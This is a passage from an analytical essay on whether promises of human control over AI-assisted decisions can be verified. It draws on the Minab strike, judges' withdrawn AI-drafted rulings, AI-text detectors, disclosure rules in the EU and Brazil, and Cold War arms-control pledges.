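On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and reported grounds to believe the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were reportedly children. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

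Little is established about the software. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using these tools and insists that humans made the final decisions. That statement covers the whole campaign and doesn't show what happened at Minab.

The more specific claims come from a Bloomberg investigation published by September, almost seven months after the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, concludes that the underlying problem was that the military's record of the site had not been adequately updated after the site changed.

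These claims are plausible and fit together, but they rest on officials' accounts of a document that the public cannot read. Some retellings go further than the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan 2026), from a partisan newsletter, repeats the Bloomberg findings, but its headline presents one of several causes as the only one. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI. The report that Maven recommended the site also does not show which program inside Maven did so. It could have been a language model, an image-recognition program or a simple search of an old target database.

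The same mistake is possible without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on maps and databases that did not show its current location. A human analyst reading the same outdated record might also have put the Minab school on the list. The allegation about AI is that people doing the software's work themselves would have had more time to notice the mistake. To test this, an investigator would need to know what people did after the recommendation arrived, including which images they opened and how recent those were.

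Nobody has published that information. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, because American procedure calls for it, but his belief can't replace the records. By that date the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

If he is right, Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot was kept at Minab. An officer could have approved the target in good faith, relying on a false record, or clicked through a list without reading it. The promise as worded covers both cases, although most people who heard it probably thought it meant more than clicking through a list.

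Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The wider use of AI could be sensible, since a program that compared every old record with a recent photograph might have flagged the school. But it also adds another program for officers to trust and for outsiders to ask about.

### What Congress must be told

America's defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Legislators should therefore hear if the Pentagon relaxes the directive, which OpenAI's contract refers to. The act for fiscal 2025 also requires yearly reports to Congress until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

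These duties cover only autonomous weapons. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve does not count as one, even if the officer approves every proposal, so the Pentagon could file a complete and honest report every year without mentioning Maven. No law appears to require it to tell Congress how often officers reject the software's proposals or how long they spend on each, though a committee could ask for those figures.

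Congress received letters about Anthropic because the law behind the first designation requires the secretary to explain to the relevant committees why he is excluding a supplier. The California court noted that the letters did not describe what less drastic measures he had considered. Legislators therefore had a legal right to an explanation when the Pentagon removed a model from its targeting system, though they apparently had no such right when it added one.

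## Court rulings: what the parties and the public can see

The Pentagon had to explain itself to Congress over Anthropic only because one procurement law required it. Judges in most legal systems must give written reasons for their important decisions, which the losing side can read. This makes a court much easier to check than a military headquarters or a warning centre. But judges still think, confer and draft in private, and the courts' pledges are about that work.

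### What courts publish and what they keep private

Under the principle of *open justice*, courts hear cases and give their reasons in public, partly so that people can check the judges. In an American federal lawsuit, the docket is a public online list of what each side filed, what the judge ordered, and when. The ruling cites the statutes, earlier cases and evidence it relies on, and anyone can look these up. Unlike people in a building on a military target list, both sides in a lawsuit can see the evidence and respond to it. The losing side's lawyers know the file thoroughly and have a reason to look for errors in the ruling. If they appeal, more judges read it.

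Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside the judge's chambers. A federal judge typically has a few law clerks, mostly recent graduates, who research the law and often write the first draft of an opinion. Their memos and drafts stay private, as do the judges' discussions with each other. American courts also generally refuse to let parties question judges about how they reached a decision, a rule the Supreme Court endorsed in *United States v. Morgan* in 1941. There are decent reasons for these limits. Clerks would be less frank if the parties could read their memos, and judges would struggle to finish cases if every losing party could cross-examine them.

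Published reasons justify the result, but they may not describe how the judge reached it. Judges signed text written by others long before chatbots existed, including draft orders supplied by the winning side's lawyers. Outsiders have always had to trust that the judge considered a draft before signing it.

### Two rulings withdrawn in July 2025

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July one of the company's lawyers sent him a letter listing mistakes in the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. It also attributed statements to CorMedix and its chief executive that nobody had accused them of making.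 Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then lawyers in a similar lawsuit had cited it to their own judge, and their opponents had to point out the errors there too.

On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeals court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited declarations from four people who, in the court's words, "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days, and Magnolia Tribune says both sides had noticed them. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

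Neither judge mentioned AI at first. Neals's docket entry stated that the opinion had been entered in error, and his chambers declined to comment. Wingate attributed the problems to "clerical errors" and on 1 August refused to explain further, as ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reported. Journalists were already asking whether a chatbot was involved. An anonymous source told the press that a "temporary assistant" in Neals's chambers had used one.

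Official confirmation came only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) asked nine questions, including which AI tools the staff had used and how, and gave the judge a week to answer.

| Step | Neals (days since ruling) | Wingate (days since ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling issued | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
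| Lawyers report the errors | 22 July (22) | 22 July (2) |
| Ruling withdrawn or replaced | 23 July (23) | 23 July (3) |
| Senator asks about AI | 6 October (98) | 6 October (78) |
| Judge confirms AI use | 20 October (112) | 21 October (93) |
| Appeals court reassigns the case | – | 22 October 2026 (459) |

The state's lawyers took two days to show that Wingate's order was wrong, but it was three months before outsiders knew for certain that AI had played a part in it.

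Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against an oral rule of his chambers. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". Both judges said that an early draft had reached the docket by mistake, before the usual review. Grassley's office announced that both judges' staffs had used AI to draft the orders, which goes a little further than Neals's letter.

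These accounts are plausible, but they are about the least damaging a judge could give, and outsiders have little besides the judges' word for them. Nobody has published what the clerk or the intern typed or what the tools produced. The appeals court relied on Wingate's explanation too. The letters describe a procedural failure, a review that did not happen, but don't show how far either judge had thought about the case when the draft went out.

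Neither judge had to answer under oath. Grassley pointed out that in another case before Wingate, a lawyer suspected of filing AI-generated citations had been ordered to give a sworn explanation.

### The order that disappeared from the docket

Wingate removed his original order from public view and refused to put it back. He told the senator that leaving a flawed order on the record would cause confusion because people might cite it, and that the docket showed he had replaced it. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, found that Wingate had replaced the order without explanation and backdated the new version. According to Robinson, the judges wrote that they were "lucky" the state's lawyers had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

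A court controls its own docket, much as an army controls its own targeting logs, but the court has to send its ruling to the people it affects, who can keep a copy.

The corrected order contained another error, a citation to a nonexistent case that it attributed to a different appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today was quick to question the citation publicly, in July 2025, but only a higher court could impose consequences, and the Fifth Circuit did not rule on the matter until October 2026. It then cancelled a later order of Wingate's that had also blocked the law, and reassigned the case to another judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

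Judge Neals turned his unwritten ban on AI into a written policy and strengthened his review of drafts. Judge Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of all the cases it cites.

These are sensible measures against bad rulings, but they do little to help outsiders check who or what decided. Neals's intern broke a ban that already existed, and putting the ban in writing does not make a breach easier for outsiders to see. Wingate's letter describes no ban. If his second clerk catches every false citation, a future order could come largely from Perplexity and contain nothing to make the other side suspicious.

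### When the mistakes stop

Lawyers caught both rulings by spotting invented or distorted material. Looking for such material is a good way to find careless use of AI, and it is getting cheaper. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that let anyone compare citations with real court records. She also cites a public database of more than 2,000 decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. Most of these concern people who represented themselves, and the database mainly tracks filings by them and by lawyers. After the two judges' letters came out, *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, advised litigants to check every adverse decision for invented material, since this costs less than an appeal.

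The errors are becoming harder to find, though. In a separate case, the Fifth Circuit observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. Finding these requires reading the case, whereas a search can show within seconds that a case does not exist.

Suppose that one in five rulings drafted by a machine contains a fabrication, and that the losing side notices half of these. Each ruling then has a 10% chance of being caught, and a judge who issued twenty of them would have about an 88% chance of being caught at least once. If better models and better checking cut the share with fabrications to one in a hundred, the chance for the same twenty rulings would fall to about 10%, even though the judge was delegating just as much.

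Appeals judges ask whether a ruling is legally defensible and supported by the evidence, not who first thought of it. If a machine wrote a correct ruling and the judge signed it unread, the ruling would probably survive on appeal.

A judge could use a program to produce an error-free ruling in at least three ways. She may reach a conclusion and ask the program to write it up. She may read the program's draft, check it against the case file and be persuaded. Or she may adopt the draft because it looks professional and she has many other motions waiting. Most people would say that only the third breaches a pledge of human judgment, but the published ruling could be identical in all three cases.

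In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit reviewed a ruling on a Texas election law and could not tell whether the trial judge had used AI on the case. The judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI as an adjunct to his work on a case of that kind. The appeals judges had the ruling and the full record of the case, but they wrote, "Whether it was this case is uncertain," according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

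The trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, has spoken openly about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes an experiment in which he wrote a 130-page ruling the traditional way, released it, and only then had an AI tool draft findings from the public documents. If he was describing the same experiment to the newspaper, AI had no part in the ruling, but outsiders would know this only because he told them.

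Rodriguez estimated that the tool could have cut the work from ten months to two. The docket shows when a judge received the last filing and when the ruling came out, so a sudden increase in speed might be a weak clue that she used AI. She may also have sped up because she hired a better clerk or because a long trial ended, and a judge who wanted to hide her use of AI could wait before issuing the finished draft.

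### How many judges use AI

The best figures on American judges come from a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers emailed 502 judges, chosen at random from 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. According to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), 1.8% use AI to draft the orders or opinions they file, which would be about two of the 112.

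If those figures are right, few federal judges are close to letting AI make their decisions. The 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not answer are a larger concern. The survey went out less than six weeks after Grassley published the two letters, and a judge who let a chatbot write her rulings would have had little reason to take part, even confidentially. Only six appeals judges responded, so the survey provides almost no information about them.

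Judges may not know whether their own chambers use AI either. Neals believed his staff did not use it for research or drafting. In the survey, 20.4% of judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, about a third permitted or encouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Someone with a case in federal court usually can't tell which policy the judge's chambers has.

The court system also does not keep a full count of AI incidents. Robert Conrad, who directs the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, told Grassley that his office did not systematically track cases where judges had acted over suspected AI use in filings and knew of them only anecdotally.

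### Can software recognize a machine-written opinion?

Readers mostly can't tell whether a machine wrote a text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people identified machine-written text with 50% to 55% accuracy, which is close to chance. In one study it cites, readers recognized human writing 67% of the time but machine writing as little as 32% of the time.

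Software does better in some conditions. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who sue without a lawyer, ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Pangram flagged more than 18% of those from 2026. Of 800 complaints from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, it flagged one, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. That suggests a false alarm rate of roughly one in 800, but the true rate could easily be several times higher because the estimate is based on a single false alarm.

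Other results are much less reassuring. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported that a detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of Californian complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which make AI text harder to tell from human text. The Stanford researchers recalibrated their detectors using filings with hallucinated citations, which must have come from AI, and found signs of AI use in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined in Santa Clara County. These filings are reliable examples of AI writing, but they come from people who did not check their work, and an AI draft edited by a careful clerk may look quite different.

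Editing is a serious problem for detectors. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Suppose a court issues 10,000 opinions, of which a machine drafted 200, and the false alarm rate is one in 800. The detector would wrongly flag about 12 opinions. If it caught 70% of the machine drafts, it would also flag 140 correctly, and about 92% of its flags would be right. If clerks reworded the drafts and it caught only 5%, it would find 10, and a flag would be more likely wrong than right. (This combines figures from different detectors, so it is only a rough guide.)

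These tests all used complaints or other kinds of text, so their results may not hold for court opinions. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal analyses of federal court opinions, but these are a poor basis for accusing a judge. Even fewer tools exist for courts that work in other languages. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* found some commercial detectors for Swedish but none that the public could freely use.

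Even when a detector correctly flags machine-written sentences in a ruling, the judge may not have used AI. Judges quote the parties' filings at length and sometimes adopt a lawyer's draft order, so the sentences may have come from a lawyer's chatbot. Detectors can't show whether a particular judge made up her own mind. They are more useful for estimating how common AI drafting is across a whole court, where a few wrong flags do little harm.

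### Rules that widen or narrow the view

On 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals withdrew his opinion and Wingate replaced his order, the Administrative Office issued interim guidance to the federal courts. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends only that users consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

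Some judges volunteer much more. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, wrote separate opinions in two cases explaining how he had asked chatbots what ordinary words and phrases meant. Readers could see his questions and the chatbots' answers, and try the same questions themselves. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, uses these opinions to examine how the design of such tools shapes the way judges use them, an analysis that was possible only because Newsom had published the details.

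A duty to disclose would make such openness normal. Breaking it would also be easier to condemn than a lapse in attention, because the judge would be hiding something she had been told to reveal. But judges can disclose only the AI use they know about. Neals could not have disclosed his intern's use of ChatGPT because the intern had not told him. A standard line in every ruling that "AI tools assisted the court" would soon mean very little, because ordinary legal research software now contains AI. Both judges noted in their letters that even their citation checkers contain it.

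The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Such systems must automatically record events while they run, and the courts that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Courts must also tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

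A log is better evidence than a judge's recollection, since it could show that a clerk asked an AI system for a full draft before the judge had opened the file. But the six-month minimum for keeping logs is rather short. If the same minimum had applied to Wingate's order, the log would have existed when Grassley asked his questions, but the court could have deleted it nine months before the Fifth Circuit ruled. The Act does not give the parties a general right to read the logs, and regulators are not allowed to interfere with judges' independence. The Act's duties also depend on a system's intended purpose, so a clerk who uses a general chatbot on her phone may well fall outside them.

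Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Under the resolution, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped draft it. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically record the use of AI for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

This division is sensible because an auditor can find every recorded use without relying on the judge's memory or candour, even though the parties may learn nothing about their own case. If the council published totals for each court, citizens would know more about AI drafting than they could learn from any detector. Like the European logs, the register presumably misses any use of a private account on a clerk's own laptop. It also doesn't show whether the judge thought hard about the case, only that a machine helped with the writing.

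**France's ban on profiling.** Since 2019, French law has forbidden anyone to reuse the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Legislators wanted to prevent pressure on individual judges and to stop litigants from using statistics to shop for a favourable court. These fears are reasonable, and they also apply to AI detection, because wrongly flagging a ruling as AI-written could ruin a judge's reputation.

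The ban nonetheless rules out one of the more promising ways to investigate a suspicion, which is to compare a judge's recent rulings with those she wrote before chatbots existed. A judge with twenty years on the bench has left a large sample of earlier writing, and a researcher could check whether her writing style, her speed and the share of motions she grants all changed in the same month. An American researcher may do this with any federal judge, using free public archives. In France, publishing such a comparison under the judge's name would probably be a crime. Researchers there could presumably still study a whole court without naming anyone, which might show that AI drafting had become common but would not identify the judges who used it.

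## Three earlier pledges that could not be checked

Most pledges of human control are only a few years old, so there is little record of how they turn out. During the Cold War and just after it, governments made other promises with no agreed means of checking them. Defectors, archives and retired officers have since partly revealed what became of three of them.

### The ban on germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's original draft included on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped them when they negotiated the final text. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the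 Soviet Union had a veto.

The promise required little of the United States and Britain, because both had already given up such weapons. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed. The programme eventually occupied 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war and could together have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

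In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed tainted meat. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* recounts that American intelligence analysts doubted this. But people do catch anthrax from meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. To refute it, an investigator would have needed autopsy results and a map of where the victims had been, and the Soviet authorities controlled both. Russian President Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

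Outsiders got much better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to the University of Maryland (2013). By then the Soviet Union had been in breach for more than 14 years. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work violated the treaty. If that is true, a whistleblower channel would have been no use for years, because even an institute director willing to report a breach did not know he was taking part in one.

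The programme continued after its exposure. American and British officials protested in March 1990 and then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times up to July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew of it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes Kremlin documents showing that officials decided after the defection to keep hiding the programme. Russia admitted it only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and about 17 years after the treaty took effect. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, left that autumn. His memoir, *Biohazard*, puts the number of sites at more than forty.

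In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so dragged on until 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main laboratories were still closed. Western governments did gain access to the civilian sites by paying to convert the work there to peaceful uses. Russia maintains that it has no illegal programme, but Western officials still have doubts, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

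The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which kept its word. After President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army told the Soviets that the American programme was secretly continuing. The White House learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false messages had not influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. But a Soviet official who believed them could not have asked to visit an American laboratory, and the United States had no agreed way to show that weapons work there had stopped.

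From 1995, the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and company secrets, and the talks never recovered. The first objection had some force, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a government can clean it before visitors arrive. Still, regular visits would have made it harder to run forty sites for two decades.

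### The Soviet promise not to go first

In June 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge took effect the moment the Soviet representative announced it to the General Assembly, according to the text kept by the United Nations. It required no change to any weapon. A missile built for retaliation can also be used to strike first, so outsiders could not have told from anything they could inspect whether the promise was sincere.

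Some evidence came from East Germany, a member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Many of the East German army's planning documents had been destroyed by the time Germany reunified in October 1990, but the West German government took over about 25,000 others. The German Defence Ministry published a study of these in 1992, which appears in English in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (Békés and Kramer 1992).

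The study found that Warsaw Pact forces had rehearsed both a surprise nuclear first strike and a nuclear response in their exercises. In one 1980 exercise, Soviet and East German forces had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield. The exercise papers contained no plans for nuclear use for some time after 1981, but such plans appeared again in 1988. A 1989 exercise simulated 76 nuclear strikes on Schleswig-Holstein, in northern West Germany.

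The gap in the mid-1980s is what we would expect if the armed forces had taken the pledge seriously, but it is weak evidence because standing orders required officers to destroy the papers from the largest manoeuvres, and only the 1983 set survived intact. The later exercises don't prove that the armed forces disregarded the pledge, either. An army that had sincerely promised not to use nuclear weapons first would still practise retaliating, and NATO openly reserved the right to use them first.

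Historians read the documents differently. Boll (1994), in *By Blood, Not Ballots*, argues that Soviet commanders would have had permission to use nuclear weapons from the start of an offensive. He infers this from war games between 1979 and 1990. Three of them took place before the pledge, and he does not specify which side used nuclear weapons first in the later ones. The National Security Archive (2005) announced a collection of Warsaw Pact documents, edited by Vojtech Mastny and Malcolm Byrne, that reveals plans to use nuclear weapons first, ostensibly to pre-empt NATO. It cites two documents as evidence, but they are from 1977 and 1978, so they can't show whether the plans changed after the pledge.

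People who had worked in the Soviet system disagreed too. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Surikov, a weapons specialist, said that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because informed leaders doubted that their missiles and communications would survive an attack. According to another interview there, Korobushin, a former officer, was convinced that nobody on the Soviet side was capable of starting a nuclear war. They may have meant different things, since someone who fires because he is certain the enemy is about to fire may not think he is starting a war, though he would still break the pledge.

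American intelligence expected roughly that. According to a declassified assessment in the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt a large-scale NATO nuclear attack or to avoid general defeat. The pledge would therefore have failed in the situations where it mattered.

The Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons in war, so it kept the promise as far as anyone could observe. No one knows whether it would have kept it if it had been losing a war, and its leaders may not have known either. Outsiders waited eight years for the files of East Germany, a junior ally, and these described what armies practised. The files contain nothing about how Moscow would have made the political decision, and former East German officials said they learned nothing of real Soviet plans outside the exercises.

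Rivals had little reason to rely on such a promise in the meantime. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) studied reactions to the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. They concluded that adversaries believe such a pledge only when relations are already fairly good or when the country making it cannot strike first.

Russia dropped the no-first-use pledge in a new military doctrine in November 1993. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons* reported that Russia now reserved the option of using nuclear weapons against any aggressor, including a non-nuclear state allied with a nuclear power. The Los Angeles Times editorial *New Hot Air After Old?* called the old promise "no more than hot air to begin with".

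The Soviet Union's 1982 no-first-use pledge could still have been sincere when it was made. *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* argues that states tend to choose their policy on first use according to the balance of conventional forces. In 1982 the Soviet Union had an enormous army in Europe and could plausibly hope to win without nuclear weapons. By 1993 Russia's army had decayed, and the pledge no longer suited it.

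Russia also had a reason to withdraw the pledge publicly, since a threat deters only those who know about it, as with Perimeter. A government that let software take over a decision might gain speed without telling anyone, so outsiders shouldn't expect it to announce the change.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would have their strategic missiles "detargeted" by 30 May. The full text of the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) contains no provision for checking this. The agreement is the closest precedent for a promise about a software setting, because it concerned data in the missiles' guidance computers and left the missiles, silos and crews as they were.

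Three of the four American missile types would carry no target data. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that constantly needed a reference point, so the Air Force set it to open ocean, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Accounts of the Russian side conflict. Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, wrote in The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* that Russia would remove the flight programs from all its strategic missiles. *Strategic Detargeting*, by the defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer in the same newspaper, suggested that Russian missiles received their targets together with the launch signal, so there was probably very little to remove. Blair, who had earlier revealed how Perimeter worked, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that the Russians switched their missiles to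 a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in memory.

These three descriptions of one setting came from well-informed people, and no outsider could tell which was right by looking at a missile. An inspector would have had to read the memory of the guidance computer, which by Blair's account also held the secret list of targets. Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, cited a July 1996 letter in which Defense Secretary William Perry told Congress that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". Russia could not check the American missiles either.

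The result of any inspection would have been out of date almost at once anyway. Blair testified that the Russian General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim all its silo-based missiles at the United States in ten seconds. American missiles could switch back just as fast. Russian commanders gave longer times but openly said that their missiles could be re-aimed. Waller (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, quotes the head of the missile forces as telling American television in January 1995 that most of the missiles could be retargeted and launched within minutes. A Russian admiral said that submarines would need up to an hour.

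Kozin thought checking was possible. He described forgery-proof tags on each missile's computer, which the other side could read by satellite, though hardly on a submerged submarine. Mittelsteadt later proposed a similar device to report a hash of a weapon's software. Tags could have confirmed that missiles had no targets on ordinary days, but in a crisis they would have given perhaps ten seconds' notice of a change.

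Being shown a screen is a poor substitute for such a device. In the autumn of 1997 General Eugene Habiger, who commanded America's strategic nuclear forces, visited his Russian counterpart, who opened a page on his computer that listed the location of every nuclear weapon in his command. Habiger could not read Russian, though he worked out for himself that the system updated at six every morning. He told reporters at a Pentagon briefing (*DoD News Briefing*, 1997) that his counterpart had explained what was on the screen and that he believed him.

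One of the two main claims made by defenders of detargeting was that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a city. This was true of American missiles, which would have fallen in the ocean. But Blair said that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. If he was right, the agreement protected only against accidental American launches.

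Proponents also said that the agreement had symbolic value because it showed how much relations had improved since the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. Kozin expected it to reduce constant psychological pressure. A pledge that nobody can check may still be useful as a symbol, but its value in an emergency is doubtful. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and Yeltsin joined an emergency conference on whether to launch. If he had ordered a launch, the missiles' peacetime setting would have delayed it by seconds.

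Critics objected less to the agreement than to what politicians claimed about it. In an election debate in October 1996 Clinton said, "There are no nuclear missiles pointed at the children of the United States tonight". His claim included China's missiles, although Beijing had turned down his offer of a similar agreement. Representative Curt Weldon, who wanted more spending on missile defence, counted 130 such statements by the president. In June 1997 he asked the House to make Clinton certify whether the United States could verify the claim. According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), his opponent in the debate, Ronald Dellums, agreed with him on the substance. Dellums objected only that no president could certify such things and suggested asking for a report instead.

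Weldon had his own cause to promote, but he was right about this. The presidents had promised to give an order, and Clinton then told voters as fact that the Russians had carried it out. The Pentagon had already told Congress that it couldn't confirm this.

The United States repeated the promise in June 1998, when it and China announced that they would stop aiming missiles at each other. Ten days later, a Pentagon spokesman said that nobody had worked out any details and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

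### How these cases compare with promises about human decisions

| Pledge | Was it kept? | What told outsiders most | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons ban, in force 1975 | By the US and Britain, as far as is known, but not by the Soviet Union | A defector | 14½ years |
| Soviet no first use, 1982 | Never tested in war | East German army papers | 8 years |
| Detargeting, 1994 | The US says it complied. Russian compliance is unconfirmed | Officials and officers who said how fast they could reverse it | Weeks |

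The evidence in these cases came from people who talked and from the papers of a state that had ceased to exist, never from a procedure the parties had agreed on. The last row shows the quickest disclosure, because Russian commanders were happy to advertise that Russia could reverse the setting. Outsiders did not learn whether Russia had ever changed it.

In one respect, a promise that humans will decide is harder to check than the germ weapons ban, because breaking it may take only a program and people who routinely agree with its output. The Soviet germ weapons programme needed dozens of sites, and an accident at one of them killed people in a large city.

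A state could not have hidden a breach of the no-first-use pledge, because outsiders would have noticed the explosion. If a state launched a missile on a machine's decision, outsiders would see the explosion but would not know that the state had broken its pledge of human control.

Detargeting comes closer, but the owner could always check the setting to find out whether the promise held. A commander has no such setting to check to see whether officers really weigh the software's proposals. The officers themselves may not realize they are helping to break a promise, just as Pasechnik said he did not realize it for years.

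These three episodes are also a biased sample, because historians can study only the cheating that was discovered. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* names two notable violators, the Soviet Union and Iraq. The Soviet Union collapsed, and Iraq lost a war and had to admit UN inspectors. A government that cheated without collapsing or losing a war might not be on the list. The article also notes that no state today declares that it has or wants biological weapons, but the Soviet Union never made such a declaration.

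The bias can also run the other way. A list of famous cases may make unchecked promises look worse than they are, because governments that quietly keep them seldom produce defectors or congressional hearings. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms agreements despite its violators. They may be right, but nobody can calculate the ban's compliance rate without knowing how many violators there were.

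The same gap affects any estimate of how long cheating stays hidden. The figure of 14½ years before Pasechnik's defection comes from one programme that somebody exposed. Programmes that nobody has exposed have no end date, so leaving them out makes the average delay look shorter than it is.

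## Whether a pledge is easier to make when cheating would go unseen

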